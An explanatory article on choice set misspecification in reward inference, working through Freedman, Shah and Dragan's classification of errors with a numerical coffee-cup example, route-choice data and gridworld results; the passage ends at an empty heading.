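# Choice set misspecification: inferring rewards from human choices when the assumed options are wrong

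## How a learner infers a reward from a choice

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from the choices they make. Engineers use it when a goal is hard to write down, such as the right balance of speed and caution in a self-driving car, but people can still show, correct or compare behaviour. The method requires an assumption about which options the person was choosing among. Choice set misspecification is a mistake in that assumption. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) introduced the idea in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, using the example of a trip to the supermarket.

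In the paper's example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper, looks dull and holds more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot observes the purchase and assumes that the shopper compared both packs, so it infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The purchase was sensible and the robot's reasoning follows from its premises, but the robot is wrong about which options the shopper considered.

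### The choice model

Freedman and colleagues took their formal setting from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). Its basic unit is the trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, such as the whole movement of a robot arm from picking up a cup to putting it down. A reward function r assigns a number to every trajectory, and a higher number means the person wants that behaviour more. The choice set C contains the options the person picks from.

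An option can be an instruction or a button press as well as a trajectory. A reward function defined on trajectories doesn't assign a reward to a sentence like "Do not go over the water", so the framework adds a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The sentence maps to the trajectories that stay off the water. Pressing the off button maps to whatever the robot had done up to that moment, followed by standing still. If the option is already a trajectory, ψ leaves it unchanged.

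The person then picks option c with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, the chosen one included. (If ψ maps an option to several possible trajectories, their expected reward takes the place of r.) Researchers call a person who fits this formula Boltzmann-rational. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best available option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. Most methods fix β in advance, a practice that *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes as standard.

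Two arguments support the exponential form. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, supposes that a person settles for options that are good enough, so that the average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many probability distributions over the options have that average. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of these, which means that it assumes nothing further about the person. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. The second argument comes from older work on discrete choice by psychologists and transport economists, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. If a person perceives each option's reward plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve), the same exponential form results. With only two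 options, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option depends on the difference between the two rewards. Developers of language models commonly fit that model to human judgements about pairs of answers.

Both arguments start from a known set C. They justify the shape of the curve but don't help determine which options belong in C.

### What the denominator does

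The learner sees the chosen option, c_H, and wants the reward. It starts with a prior P(r) over candidate rewards and an assumed choice set, C_R. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the choice (with ψ left out for brevity):

P(r | c_H, C_R) ∝ P(r) · exp(β · r(c_H)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum over c′ in C_R.

The assumed choice set appears only in the denominator. The prior does not depend on it, and the numerator depends only on the chosen option, which the learner has observed.

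The sum in the denominator is the same for every option the person might have picked, but it differs between candidate rewards. Because the learner is comparing candidate rewards, the sum does not cancel out of the Bayesian calculation as a constant would.

A rearrangement in Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, makes its role easier to see. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator turns the fraction into

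1 / (1 + Σ exp(β · (r(c′) − r(c_H)))),

where the sum now runs over the rejected options only. Each rejected option contributes one term. If a candidate reward makes a rejected option much worse than the chosen one, its term is close to zero and costs that candidate almost nothing. If the two options are equally good, the term is 1. If the rejected option is better, the term grows exponentially with the margin and the candidate loses most of its probability. So a choice is evidence only against the options that the person, on the learner's assumption, passed over. An option missing from C_R contributes no term at all, however good or bad it may be.

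In the peanut example, the robot assumes a choice set of two packs, so the sum has one term, and the fraction exceeds one half only for rewards that rank the flashy pack above the plain one. Those rewards become more probable. But the shopper's real choice set contained only the flashy pack, which leaves the sum empty. The fraction then equals 1 under every candidate reward, so the posterior equals the prior, and the robot should have learned nothing about packaging from the purchase. If the shopper had also considered leaving without peanuts, the purchase would show that the flashy pack was probably worth its price, but not how it compares with the plain one.

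The rearranged formula contains only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change its result. A learner therefore cannot infer the absolute level of a reward, however many choices it observes. Zeng and colleagues similarly note that the reward that best fits a set of preferences is not unique in general, and that making it unique requires fixing the reward of some reference option first.

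When β is very large the probabilities turn into constraints. Every term in the sum then heads either to zero or to infinity, unless there is a tie, and a candidate reward survives only if

r(ψ(c_H)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every c in C_R.

Each rejected option constrains the reward, because the chosen option must have a reward at least as high. If k options tie for the highest reward under a candidate reward function, a person with that reward function picks each of them with probability 1/k, so a tie lowers the candidate's likelihood without ruling it out. In the supermarket example, the robot infers that the shopper likes the flashy pack at least as much as the plain one, which may well be false.

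### Explicit and implicit choice sets

Sometimes the learner knows the choice set because somebody built it. When an experimenter plays two clips side by side and asks which is better, the choice set is those two clips. Jeon and colleagues call such a set explicit. In a demonstration, the set is implicit. When a person guides a robot arm across a table, the alternatives are all the other movements the person might have shown. Nobody lists these movements, so the learner's designer has to assume what they are.

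There is a good reason to accept this. A person can search a space of movements far too large for anyone to display, so one demonstration can carry more information than one comparison. Jeon and colleagues named the price in the same passage in 2020. An implicit set is risky, they wrote, "since it is not explicitly observed, we may get it wrong", and the inferred reward may be worse as a result. Milli repeated the warning in her thesis two years later. It has not gone out of date: Zeng and colleagues, writing a tutorial for people who train language models, still count complete information about the menu of available choices among the assumptions that limit learning from demonstrations. In their setting an expert writes a model answer to a prompt, and the menu is every answer the expert could have written. (Corrections, instructions and other kinds of feedback each bring a choice set of their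 own.)

People may not fully take in the options they are shown. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers raters who see exactly two answers and have limited attention. A near-even split of votes may mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one is much better for a reason that is hard to spot. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, and found more cycles in the preferences than sampling noise explains. No single reward scale can represent such cycles. Uneven attention would produce them, but so could voters with different tastes. In these comparisons the list of options was right, and the problem was how people evaluated them.

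### When the two sets differ

The true choice set, C_H, contains the options that the person could take and considered. The assumed choice set, C_R, contains the options that the learner believes the person was choosing among. The person picks from C_H, but the learner updates its beliefs about the reward as if the pick had come from C_R. Freedman and colleagues define choice set misspecification as C_H ≠ C_R. The two sets can differ in several ways, some of which harm the inference more than others.

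C_R should contain the options open to the person, which are easy to confuse with the actions the robot itself can perform. A robot arm may be able to hold a cup level while a person steering it with a joystick cannot get it to do so. Level trajectories are then among the robot's possible actions but not in C_H, and a designer who copies the robot's actions into C_R has misspecified the choice set. C_R and C_H can also differ because the person doesn't consider every available option. In the peanuts example, the shopper could have reached for the plain pack but never considered it.

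Two other errors can look like choice set misspecification to an observer. The first is a wrong β, where the learner has the right list of options but misjudges how reliably the person picks from it. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high does the most harm, because the learner becomes overconfident and treats the person's slips as evidence of what they want. The second is the person's own mistaken belief about how the world works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) describe a person who acts nearly optimally given what they wrongly believe each action will do. A learner that assumes those beliefs are accurate infers the wrong reward.

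### A cup of coffee

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives an example simple enough to work through with numbers. A user steers an assistive robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints and the user is inexperienced, so even the user's best attempt spills at least three quarters of the coffee. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the user wants the cup upright, or the user wants the coffee spilled.

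In a numerical version, an option is the share u of the coffee that stays in the cup, which can be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The two candidate rewards are "keep", with r = +u, and "spill", with r = −u. Each has a prior probability of 1/2, and β = 4. The person wants to keep the coffee but can keep only 1/4 or 1/2 of it, so C_H = {1/4, 1/2}. The person chooses the better of the two, u = 1/2.

Suppose first that the learner has the right choice set, so that C_R = C_H. The calculation then runs as follows.

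| Step | Keep (r = +u) | Spill (r = −u) |
|---|---|---|
| β · r for the rejected option, u = 1/4 | 1 | −1 |
| β · r for the chosen option, u = 1/2 | 2 | −2 |
| Exponential for the rejected option | e = 2.718 | 1/e = 0.368 |
| Exponential for the chosen option | e² = 7.389 | 1/e² = 0.135 |
| Denominator: sum of the two exponentials | 10.107 | 0.503 |
| Probability of showing 1/2 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Multiplied by the prior, 1/2 | 0.366 | 0.134 |
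| Posterior, after dividing by their total of 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The probability of showing 1/2 is e²/(e + e²) = e/(1 + e) under "keep" and 1/(1 + e) under "spill". These two probabilities add up to 1 and the priors are equal, so the posterior for "keep" is also e/(1 + e), or about 0.73.

Half the coffee is on the floor, but the learner still concludes that the person probably wanted it in the cup. The person kept 1/2 in the cup when the only alternative was 1/4. The learner leaves out 0, 3/4 and 1 because the person could not have shown them.

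The posterior is only 0.73 because β = 4 allows for mistakes: someone who wanted to spill would still show 1/2 instead of 1/4 about 27 per cent of the time. A second, independent demonstration of 1/2 would raise the posterior to 0.88, as would doubling β to 8 with a single demonstration. As β grows, the posterior approaches 1, because "spill" violates the only inequality, r(1/2) ≥ r(1/4). If β, the prior and the single demonstration stay the same, a learner can reach a different posterior only by assuming a different choice set.

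## Five ways the assumed choice set can be wrong

Freedman and colleagues sort the many ways a learner can assume the wrong choice set by two properties. One is which sets contain c*, the option with the highest true reward in C_R and C_H combined. The class code begins with A if c* is in both sets and with B if it is only in the assumed set.

The other property, shown by the number in the code, is how the two sets overlap. In classes numbered 1, the assumed set is a subset of the true one because the learner has left out real options. In classes numbered 2, it is a superset because the learner has added options the person did not have. In classes numbered 3, the learner has done both, so the sets only partly overlap.

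| Where the best option lies | C_R is a subset of C_H | C_R is a superset of C_H | C_R and C_H partly overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both sets | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Only in the assumed set | (cannot occur) | B2 | B3 |

B1 cannot occur because, when C_R is a subset of C_H, c* cannot be in C_R without also being in C_H.

In an A class, a person who chooses well picks c*, so the choice looks good to a learner that knows the true reward. In a B class, even a perfect chooser picks something worse. The learner believes the person could have picked c* but didn't, so it looks for a reward that would explain why.

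### How each error arises

An A1 error happens when a person has more options than the learner assumes, but the learner's set still includes the best one. For example, a regular at a restaurant may know that the kitchen will cook several dishes that aren't on the menu, but order a printed dish because she likes it best. A learner that knows only the menu would miss some of her options but include her favorite.

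Inattention produces A2 when the overlooked option is a poor one. Suppose the plain pack in the supermarket had held stale peanuts and the shopper had still not noticed it. The robot would wrongly assume that the shopper had rejected the pack, but the shopper would have rejected it if they had seen it, so the robot's conclusion about their preferences would still be right.

Local knowledge can lead to A3. A driver takes the motorway home. She knows a farm track that is missing from the learner's map, but doesn't know a slow village road that is on it. The track and the village road are both worse than the motorway.

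Lack of skill alone can cause B2, as when the robot assumes that the inexperienced joystick user could hold the cup level. The original peanut example is also B2 if the shopper would have preferred the plain pack. Freedman and colleagues describe a less obvious cause. People tend to take the word "goal" to mean the place where a movement ends, so they consider only movements that stop there. A robot may treat the goal as just one feature of the surroundings and assume that the person also considered movements that never reach it. If one of those movements is better, the error is B2.

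Physical limits can produce B3 when the learner also omits an option the person has. A man in a wheelchair wants the jam on the top shelf but can't reach it, so he takes a jar from the middle shelf rather than one from the bottom. A learner that assumes he can reach the top shelf, and leaves the bottom jars out of the choice set, compares the jar he took only with the one he wanted more.

### The coffee example in every class

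In the coffee example, the person chose 1/2 from the true set {1/4, 1/2}. In the table below, the choice, the equal priors and β = 4 stay fixed, and only the assumed set changes.

| Assumed choice set | Class | Midpoint m | Odds of "keep" to "spill" | Posterior for "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1/4, 1/2} | none (correct) | 3/8 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| {1/2} | A1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| {0, 1/4, 1/2} | A2 | 1/4 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
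| {0, 1/2} | A3 | 1/4 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| {0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1} | B2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| {1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1} | B2 | 5/8 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| {1/2, 3/4, 1} | B3 | 3/4 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

With the A1 set, the learner has nothing to compare the choice with, so the posterior equals the prior. The A2 and A3 sets both include a total spill, which the person could not have shown. Choosing half a cup over an empty one suggests that the person wanted to keep the coffee, so the learner becomes more confident of the truth than the evidence warrants. The three B sets include cups fuller than the person could manage. In the first, the emptier cups exactly balance the fuller ones, so the learner again learns nothing. In the other two, the fuller cups dominate, so the learner concludes that the person probably wanted to spill the coffee.

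A short derivation shows why the midpoint column decides the result. Write c for the chosen share and u for any share in C_R. With equal priors, the posterior odds are the ratio of the two likelihoods:

odds = [e^(4c) / Σ e^(4u)] ÷ [e^(−4c) / Σ e^(−4u)] = e^(8c) · Σ e^(−4u) / Σ e^(4u).

If the options are evenly spaced, they are symmetric about their midpoint m, so for every option at m + d there is another at m − d. Taking the midpoint out of each sum gives Σ e^(4u) = e^(4m) · Σ e^(4d) and Σ e^(−4u) = e^(−4m) · Σ e^(−4d). The two sums over d are equal, because the values of d come in pairs of opposite sign. They cancel, which leaves

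odds = exp(8(c − m)) = exp(8(1/2 − m)), since the person chose c = 1/2.

The learner therefore favours "keep" if the chosen cup is fuller than the midpoint of the assumed range, and "spill" if it is emptier. The number of options doesn't matter if the midpoint is the same, so the learner reaches the same answer with {0, 1/4, 1/2} as with {0, 1/2}.

For any β the odds are exp(2β(c − m)), so a higher β pushes the posterior further in the same direction, as do more demonstrations. If the person shows 1/2 a second time, the learner with the B3 set squares its odds, and its posterior for "keep" drops from 0.12 to 0.02.

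The general formula also covers Jonnavittula and Losey's published version of the example. Their user spills at least three quarters of the coffee, so the best demonstration has c = 1/4, while the robot assumes the full range from an empty cup to a full one, with m = 1/2. The odds of "keep" are exp(−β/2), which is below 1 for any positive β. This agrees with their statement that the robot then comes to believe in "spill". At β = 4 the posterior for "keep" is 0.12, as low as in the B3 row above, but the error here is B2.

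That result bears on a claim by Freedman and colleagues about B3, the class with by far the highest average regret in their simulations. They argue that inference goes most badly wrong when the chosen option has a lower true reward than every alternative in C_R, and that this can happen only in B3. In A3 the person has chosen c*, so nothing in C_R can be better. In B2, C_R contains all of C_H, including whatever the person rejected as worse. They state that the argument about B2 requires at least two options in C_H. The shopper who noticed only one pack of peanuts does not meet this condition. The flashy pack was the only option in C_H and the worse of the two packs in C_R.

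The learner can favour the opposite reward even when the chosen option is not the worst in the assumed set. The set {1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1} includes one cup emptier than the chosen one, but the posterior for "keep" still falls to 0.27 because two cups are fuller.

B3 errors are sometimes mild. The class limits which errors are possible, but the particular options in the set determine which one occurs. For example, {0, 1/2, 1} and {0, 1/2, 3/4} are both B3, since each omits 1/4 and includes something better than 1/2. If the learner assumes the first set, the midpoint is 1/2 and the posterior stays at 0.50. If it assumes the second, the options are unevenly spaced, so the midpoint formula doesn't apply, but computing the sums directly gives 0.69, close to the correct 0.73.

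### When the choice looks impossible

In all five classes, the chosen option belongs to C_R. Freedman and colleagues exclude cases where the choice falls outside C_R, because these are easy to detect. An option outside C_R has probability zero under every candidate reward, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. If the person chooses such an option, the learner can detect that its model of the person is wrong and fall back on a safe default behaviour instead of relying on the inferred reward.

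This advice is sound for a learner that runs the check, but an engineer has to build the check in. Suppose the learner assumes {3/4, 1} and the person shows 1/2. A program that puts the chosen option in the numerator and sums over C_R in the denominator gets likelihoods of 0.10 under "keep" and 1.99 under "spill". The second is invalid because a probability can't exceed 1. But the program then rescales the two numbers to sum to 1 and outputs a posterior of 0.05 for "keep", which looks like any other posterior.

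Another way to lose the warning is to add the observed choice to the set. Jonnavittula and Losey call this "trivial" to do, since the robot sees the demonstration before it starts learning. In the example it turns {3/4, 1} into {1/2, 3/4, 1}, which is the B3 set from the table, and the posterior for "keep" is 0.12. The arithmetic is now valid and the conclusion is still wrong. (Their own algorithm would be unlikely to start from such a set. It begins with the demonstrations themselves and adds only alternatives that are similar or simpler.)

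Many methods of learning from demonstrations include the observed choice in the assumed set from the start, so nothing the expert does can look impossible. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) propose one such method in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*. The first term of the denominator is the demonstration, and the others are trajectories that the algorithm has generated. In their tests with a simulated moving point, they compared the demonstration with only one generated trajectory at a time. They point out a related weakness, which they consider typical of this family of methods, that some trajectory missing from the sample may be more probable than the demonstration under the inferred reward.

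An older algorithm, guided cost learning, reaches the same result for a statistical reason. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) explains that the algorithm's denominator is in principle a sum over every trajectory that the physics of the environment allows. The algorithm estimates this sum from a sample, and the estimate becomes very unreliable if the sample misses trajectories with high reward. Demonstrations usually have high reward, so the algorithm mixes them with generated trajectories in equal parts. The set of all physically possible trajectories includes every demonstration that obeys the physics. But people can rarely do everything that physics permits, so a designer who uses this set commits an A2 or B2 error by default.

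*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that gives some trajectories a probability of zero in order to infer which options the demonstrator had. The method takes the reward as known and looks for hidden constraints on what the demonstrator could do. It rejects any constraint that a demonstration violates, and among the rest it prefers those that most shrink the denominator of the choice probability. A learner that doesn't yet know the reward cannot use this method as it stands.

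### How often real choices fall outside the assumed set

Travel research gives some idea of how often a check would find the observed choice missing from the assumed set. A GPS logger records the route a traveller took, and software generates the routes the traveller might have taken. If the observed route is not among them, the choice looks impossible.

Yao and Bekhor (2020), in *Experiments on route choice set generation using a large GPS trajectory set*, tried this with 6,000 car trips in the Tel Aviv area. The fastest route for the time of day matched the observed one exactly in 37 per cent of trips. Combining all their methods based on repeated shortest-path searches, which produced about 67 different routes per trip, raised the figure to 79 per cent, so a check that required an exact match would still have rejected about one trip in five. When a generated route counted as a match if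 it shared at least 80 per cent of the observed route's length, 99 per cent of trips had a match. For long, detailed options like routes and arm movements, the frequency of "impossible" choices therefore depends heavily on how close a match the designer requires.

Car drivers in Tel Aviv may be an easy case, since many of them probably follow navigation apps. *Evaluating a data-driven approach for choice set identification* (Ton, Duives and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier studies in which route-generating software missed between 26 and 80 per cent of observed routes. The paper's own data covered 2,819 bicycle trips in the centre of Amsterdam. One algorithm, with up to 20 routes for each pair of start and end areas, reproduced 0.9 per cent of the trips exactly. Another, with up to three routes (the shortest, the one with most separate cycle path and the one with fewest intersections), reproduced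 1.4 per cent. Even when a 70 per cent overlap counted as a match, each algorithm matched only about 6 per cent of the trips. This was partly because the map lacked many of the shortcuts and pedestrian areas that cyclists use.

A learner that fell back on a safe default at every mismatch would have had about one trip in a hundred left to learn from. Ton and colleagues regard discarding such cases as the most elegant solution, but they note that in practice researchers add the missing routes to the set, and they did the same. They fitted the same kind of choice model to the same 2,249 trips with three assumed sets. One contained only the observed routes, and each of the others added the routes from one of the two algorithms. The estimated weight per kilometre, which corresponds to a reward weight multiplied by β, was −0.23 with the observed routes alone, −0.34 with the first algorithm's routes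 added, and −1.84 with the second's. The smallest estimate was imprecise, but the eightfold difference in how much cyclists seem to dislike distance came from the assumed alternatives, because the trips were the same.

Adding the chosen routes also inflates the model's fit. These routes are in the set because somebody chose them, while the generated routes are mostly ones that no cyclist in the data took. The model can therefore separate the two groups easily, and Ton and colleagues describe the resulting good fit as an artefact.

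*Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) builds its choice sets from routes that riders had taken, because the routes they considered are unobserved. It merges routes that overlap by at least 80 per cent and adds the shortest path as a rejected alternative. This method ensures that every choice in the data is possible under the model. But a rider may never have heard of a route that somebody else took, and the model still counts it as one that the rider turned down.

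So the excluded cases are common, and adding the chosen option to the assumed set usually only moves them into one of the five classes, where checking the single choice cannot reveal the error.

Freedman and colleagues also leave out the cases where the best option lies only in the true set, which would otherwise form a third row of their table. They reason that the person would choose that option and the learner would see an impossible choice. This holds if the person always picks the best option, as the simulated people in their experiments do, but a Boltzmann-rational person sometimes chooses a worse one. Suppose the true set is {1/4, 1/2} and the learner assumes {0, 1/4}. At β = 4, a person who wants to keep the coffee will show 1/4 about 27 per cent of the time. The learner will see nothing unusual and will give "keep" a posterior of 0.73. With the right set the posterior would have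 been 0.27, because the learner would have known that the person passed up a fuller cup. The wrong set happens to help here, but the learner doesn't notice the error. Further demonstrations would soon expose it, because the chance that five in a row all show 1/4 is about one in 700.

### Errors outside the classification

The five classes treat every option as either in the true set or out of it, but in practice an option's place in the set often depends on chance. A joystick user might manage to keep 3/4 of the coffee on some days and not on others, and a shopper might notice the plain pack on about half of their visits. In 1977 the economist Charles Manski proposed a model that treats the choice set as uncertain. The learner calculates the likelihood of the choice under each possible set and averages the results, weighting each set by its probability.

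Suppose the true set is equally likely to be {1/4, 1/2} or {1/4, 1/2, 3/4}, whatever the person wants. A demonstration of 1/2 then gives "keep" a posterior of 0.66, between the 0.73 and 0.50 that the two sets would give separately. Accounting for every possible set is difficult because five options form 31 non-empty sets, and 20 options form more than a million. Ton and colleagues report that researchers often consider the full model infeasible for this reason, and that nobody had yet applied it to cyclists' routes.

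The classification also compares choice sets only by which options they contain. A learner can have exactly the right options and still infer the wrong reward if it counts one of them twice or describes them differently from how the person saw them.

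## What simulated experiments found about each kind of error

The coffee example, with two candidate rewards and a few hand-picked choice sets, shows what each class of error can do, but not how often it does harm. Freedman and colleagues tried to measure this using simulated people in tiny worlds, and presented the results at a 2020 workshop on AI safety. Because the setup was so simple, the results are an early indication of which errors matter most.

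### The set-up

The experiments used four gridworlds, each a map of 20 by 20 cells. A robot starts in the upper-left corner and moves one cell at a time, straight or diagonally. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal in the lower-right corner or after 35 steps, whichever comes first. The shortest route takes 19 diagonal steps, which leaves room for detours. Some cells contain lava, in amounts between 0 and 1.

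The reward of a path has three parts: a reward for reaching the goal, a weight w_lava for each unit of lava crossed, and a weight w_alive for each step taken. The learner is given the goal reward, which is 2, and must infer the two weights, either of which may be positive or negative. The candidate pairs of weights lie on a circle, so they differ in their signs and relative sizes but not in overall size. All candidates are equally likely at the start, and the true pair is among them.

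To make the choice sets, the researchers first collected every path that is best under at least one candidate reward. They then drew random pairs of subsets from this collection, using one subset as the true set and the other as the assumed set. They used six pairs for each class in each world, or 24 pairs per class, and left out any pair in which the assumed set lacked the path the person would choose.

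For each pair of true and assumed choice sets, the simulated person showed the best path in the true set. The learner calculated one posterior using the true set and another using the assumed set. It then averaged the candidate weights under each posterior and planned the best path for each average. The researchers scored both paths with the true reward.

The simulated person never made a mistake, but the learner's formula allows for mistakes. So even the learner with the right choice set had a slightly wrong model of the person. The size of this error depends on β, which the paper doesn't report.

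### Two ways of measuring the damage

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so an uncertain learner has a posterior with high entropy. Freedman and colleagues define entropy change as the entropy of the posterior from the true set minus the entropy of the posterior from the assumed set. A positive value means the assumed set made the learner too confident, and a negative value means it made the learner too unsure.

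The other measure is regret, which is the true reward of the path planned from the correct posterior minus the true reward of the path planned from the misspecified one. The baseline is therefore a learner that knows the choice set, not the best available path. A single demonstration can leave even that learner with a poor estimate of the reward, and a wrong choice set sometimes happens to move the estimate closer to the truth, which makes regret negative. A regret of 0 means only that the two paths earn the same true reward, and both may be poor.

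The coffee example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose the robot itself can keep any share u of the coffee in the cup. If its posterior probability for "keep" is p, the expected reward of u is p·u − (1 − p)·u = (2p − 1)·u, so the robot keeps all the coffee if p is above 1/2 and spills all of it if p is below 1/2. The person wants to keep the coffee, and the correct posterior is 0.73, so a robot that assumes the correct choice set keeps all of it and earns a reward of 1.

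| Assumed set | Class | Posterior for "keep" | Entropy change (natural logarithm) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1/2} | A1 | 0.50 | −0.11 | between 0 and 1 (a tie) |
| {0, 1/4, 1/2} | A2 | 0.88 | +0.22 | 0 |
| {1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1} | B2 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| {1/2, 3/4, 1} | B3 | 0.12 | +0.22 | 1 |

In the A2 row, the learner is too confident but acts exactly as it would with the right set. In the B2 row, the belief has flipped from 0.73 to 0.27. The learner is as certain as it should be, so its entropy change is 0, but it is certain of the wrong reward, so it spills everything. A2 and B3 have the same entropy change even though one learner is right and the other is wrong, because entropy change measures certainty, not accuracy.

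### Results by class

| Class | Entropy change | Mean regret | Standard deviation of regret | Lowest and highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | mean +0.256 | 0.04 | 0.49 | not reported |
| A2 | mean −0.256 | −0.04 | 0.49 | not reported |
| A3 | positive median | −0.001 | 0.60 | −1.11 and 1.17 |
| B2 | negative median | 0.228 | 0.64 | −1.00 and 1.64 |
| B3 | no clear direction | 2.059 | 6.38 | −1.00 and 24.73 |

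The median regret was 0 in every class. Freedman and colleagues take this to mean that the wrong set often moved the posterior too little to change the robot's plan, as in the A2 row of the coffee table. (The signs for A1 and A2 are the reverse of those in the coffee example, a conflict that matters for whether a designer should assume many options or few.)

Mean regret was close to 0 in the three A classes, where the person's choice is the best option in both sets. It was higher in B2, and about nine times as high in B3 as in B2. The worst B3 case had a regret of 24.7, more than twelve times the reward for reaching the goal and fifteen times the regret of the worst B2 case.

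A few cases account for most of the average B3 regret. The mean over 24 cases was 2.059, for a total of about 49.4, and the worst case made up half of that. Without it, the mean would be 1.07. The reported standard deviation is so large that at least one other case must have had a regret above 9. But the median was 0, so at least half of the B3 errors in these worlds did no harm or even helped.

Twenty-four cases are too few to estimate these means precisely. Dividing each standard deviation by the square root of 24 gives a standard error of about 1.3 for the B3 mean and 0.13 for the B2 mean, so both means are less than two standard errors above 0. Another random draw could easily have produced a B3 mean of 1 or 4. The argument against B3 rests more on the mechanism behind the extreme cases, which doesn't depend on the sample size.

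The paper also gives quartiles for regret in A1 and A2, but they contain a misprint. The lower quartile for A1 is given as 0.1664 and the upper as 0, but a lower quartile can't exceed the upper one. Freedman and colleagues give the same figures in the workshop proceedings. If the two columns are swapped, A1 errors did more harm than good in the middle half of cases, but if a minus sign is missing, they did more good than harm. Neither explanation affects the means.

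### How the learner comes to like lava

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a person who dislikes both lava and long paths. The person's choice set contains only two paths, both bad, so the person shows the one that crosses slightly less lava.

Suppose the learner assumes a B3 set in which every other path is shorter than the chosen one and crosses less lava. If all the paths reach the goal, the goal reward cancels when the learner compares them. The difference between a rejected path and the chosen one is then

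r(c′) − r(c_H) = w_lava · (lava on c′ − lava on c_H) + w_alive · (steps in c′ − steps in c_H).

Both brackets are negative for every rejected path. If a candidate reward has two negative weights, as the true one does, the expression is positive. Every rejected path then scores higher than the chosen one, and the candidate loses probability. If both weights are positive, every rejected path scores lower and the candidate gains probability. The learner therefore infers that the person wants to walk far and through as much lava as possible.

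A single demonstration can make the learner almost certain of the opposite of the true reward. Suppose the person shows a path of 30 steps with 10 units of lava, and the learner wrongly believes that a path of 25 steps with 4 units was also available. If the true weights on steps and lava are both −0.7 and β is 1, the unavailable path is better by 0.7 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.7. Under the true reward, the learner's model gives the longer path a probability of 1/(1 + e^7.7), or about 1 in 2,200. Under the opposite reward, with both weights at +0.7, the probability is 0.9995.

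In the paper's B2 version, the assumed set also includes the path the person actually rejected. That path crosses more lava than the chosen one, which is evidence against any candidate that rewards crossing lava, so the most probable w_lava is correctly negative. But the assumed set also contains shorter paths with the same amount of lava. The learner treats these as rejected too, so it infers that the person prefers long paths.

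Two features of the experiment affect how large the B3 regrets could be. The 35-step limit caps them, because a robot that seeks lava can collect it only until the episode ends. The set of paths could make them larger. Every path in it is the best one under some candidate reward, so the learner always has a wrong reward available that perfectly explains a long path through lava. Real people also take clumsy paths that aren't best under any reward. Those would be weaker evidence for any particular wrong reward, so the experiment may overstate how confidently a learner reaches the opposite conclusion.

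### Why some errors cancel out

The regrets for A1 and A2 add up to 0. Freedman and colleagues prove that this always happens when the person makes the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped.

In the proof, X and Y are two choice sets from which the person makes the same choice, c. R(X, c) is the true reward the robot earns if it sees c, assumes the person chose from X, and acts on the resulting posterior.

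1. If the true set is X and the learner assumes Y, regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c).
2. If the true set is Y and the learner assumes X, regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c).
3. The second regret is the first with its sign reversed, because c is the same in both.
4. The two cases are equally likely, so they contribute nothing to the average. Every pair has such a partner, so the expected regret is 0.

The argument works for any measure defined as the difference between the results with the two sets, such as entropy change or the difference in the posterior for the true reward. In the coffee example, let X be {1/4, 1/2} and Y be {0, 1/4, 1/2}. A person who wants to keep the coffee and makes no mistakes picks 1/2 from both. The posterior for "keep" is 0.73 if the learner assumes X and 0.88 if it assumes Y. A learner that assumes Y when the true set is X (an A2 error) therefore puts 0.15 more probability on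 the truth than it would with the right set, and one that assumes X when the true set is Y (an A1 error) puts 0.15 less.

"Neutral" here means that the learner does no worse on average than if it knew the choice set. The learner may still do badly, and a particular error can still be harmful. The standard deviation was 0.49, so many A1 and A2 errors noticeably improved or worsened the result.

The A1 and A2 figures in the results table are not an independent test of the theorem. Their means and standard deviations match exactly, apart from the signs of the means, and their entropy quartiles match to four decimal places. Two separate random samples of 24 pairs would not match this closely. The researchers presumably made the A2 pairs by swapping the sets in the A1 pairs, in which case the theorem guarantees the symmetry.

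A3 is a better test of the theorem. In A3, the two sets overlap only partly and both contain the best option, so swapping them produces another A3 pair. The theorem therefore applies to A3 on its own if the draw is symmetric, and the observed mean regret of −0.001 fits it well. The theorem also implies that entropy change in A3 should be positive as often as negative. The positive median that the paper reports must come from chance in a small sample or from uneven sampling of the pairs, so it is weak evidence about A3 errors in general.

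### When the cancellation fails

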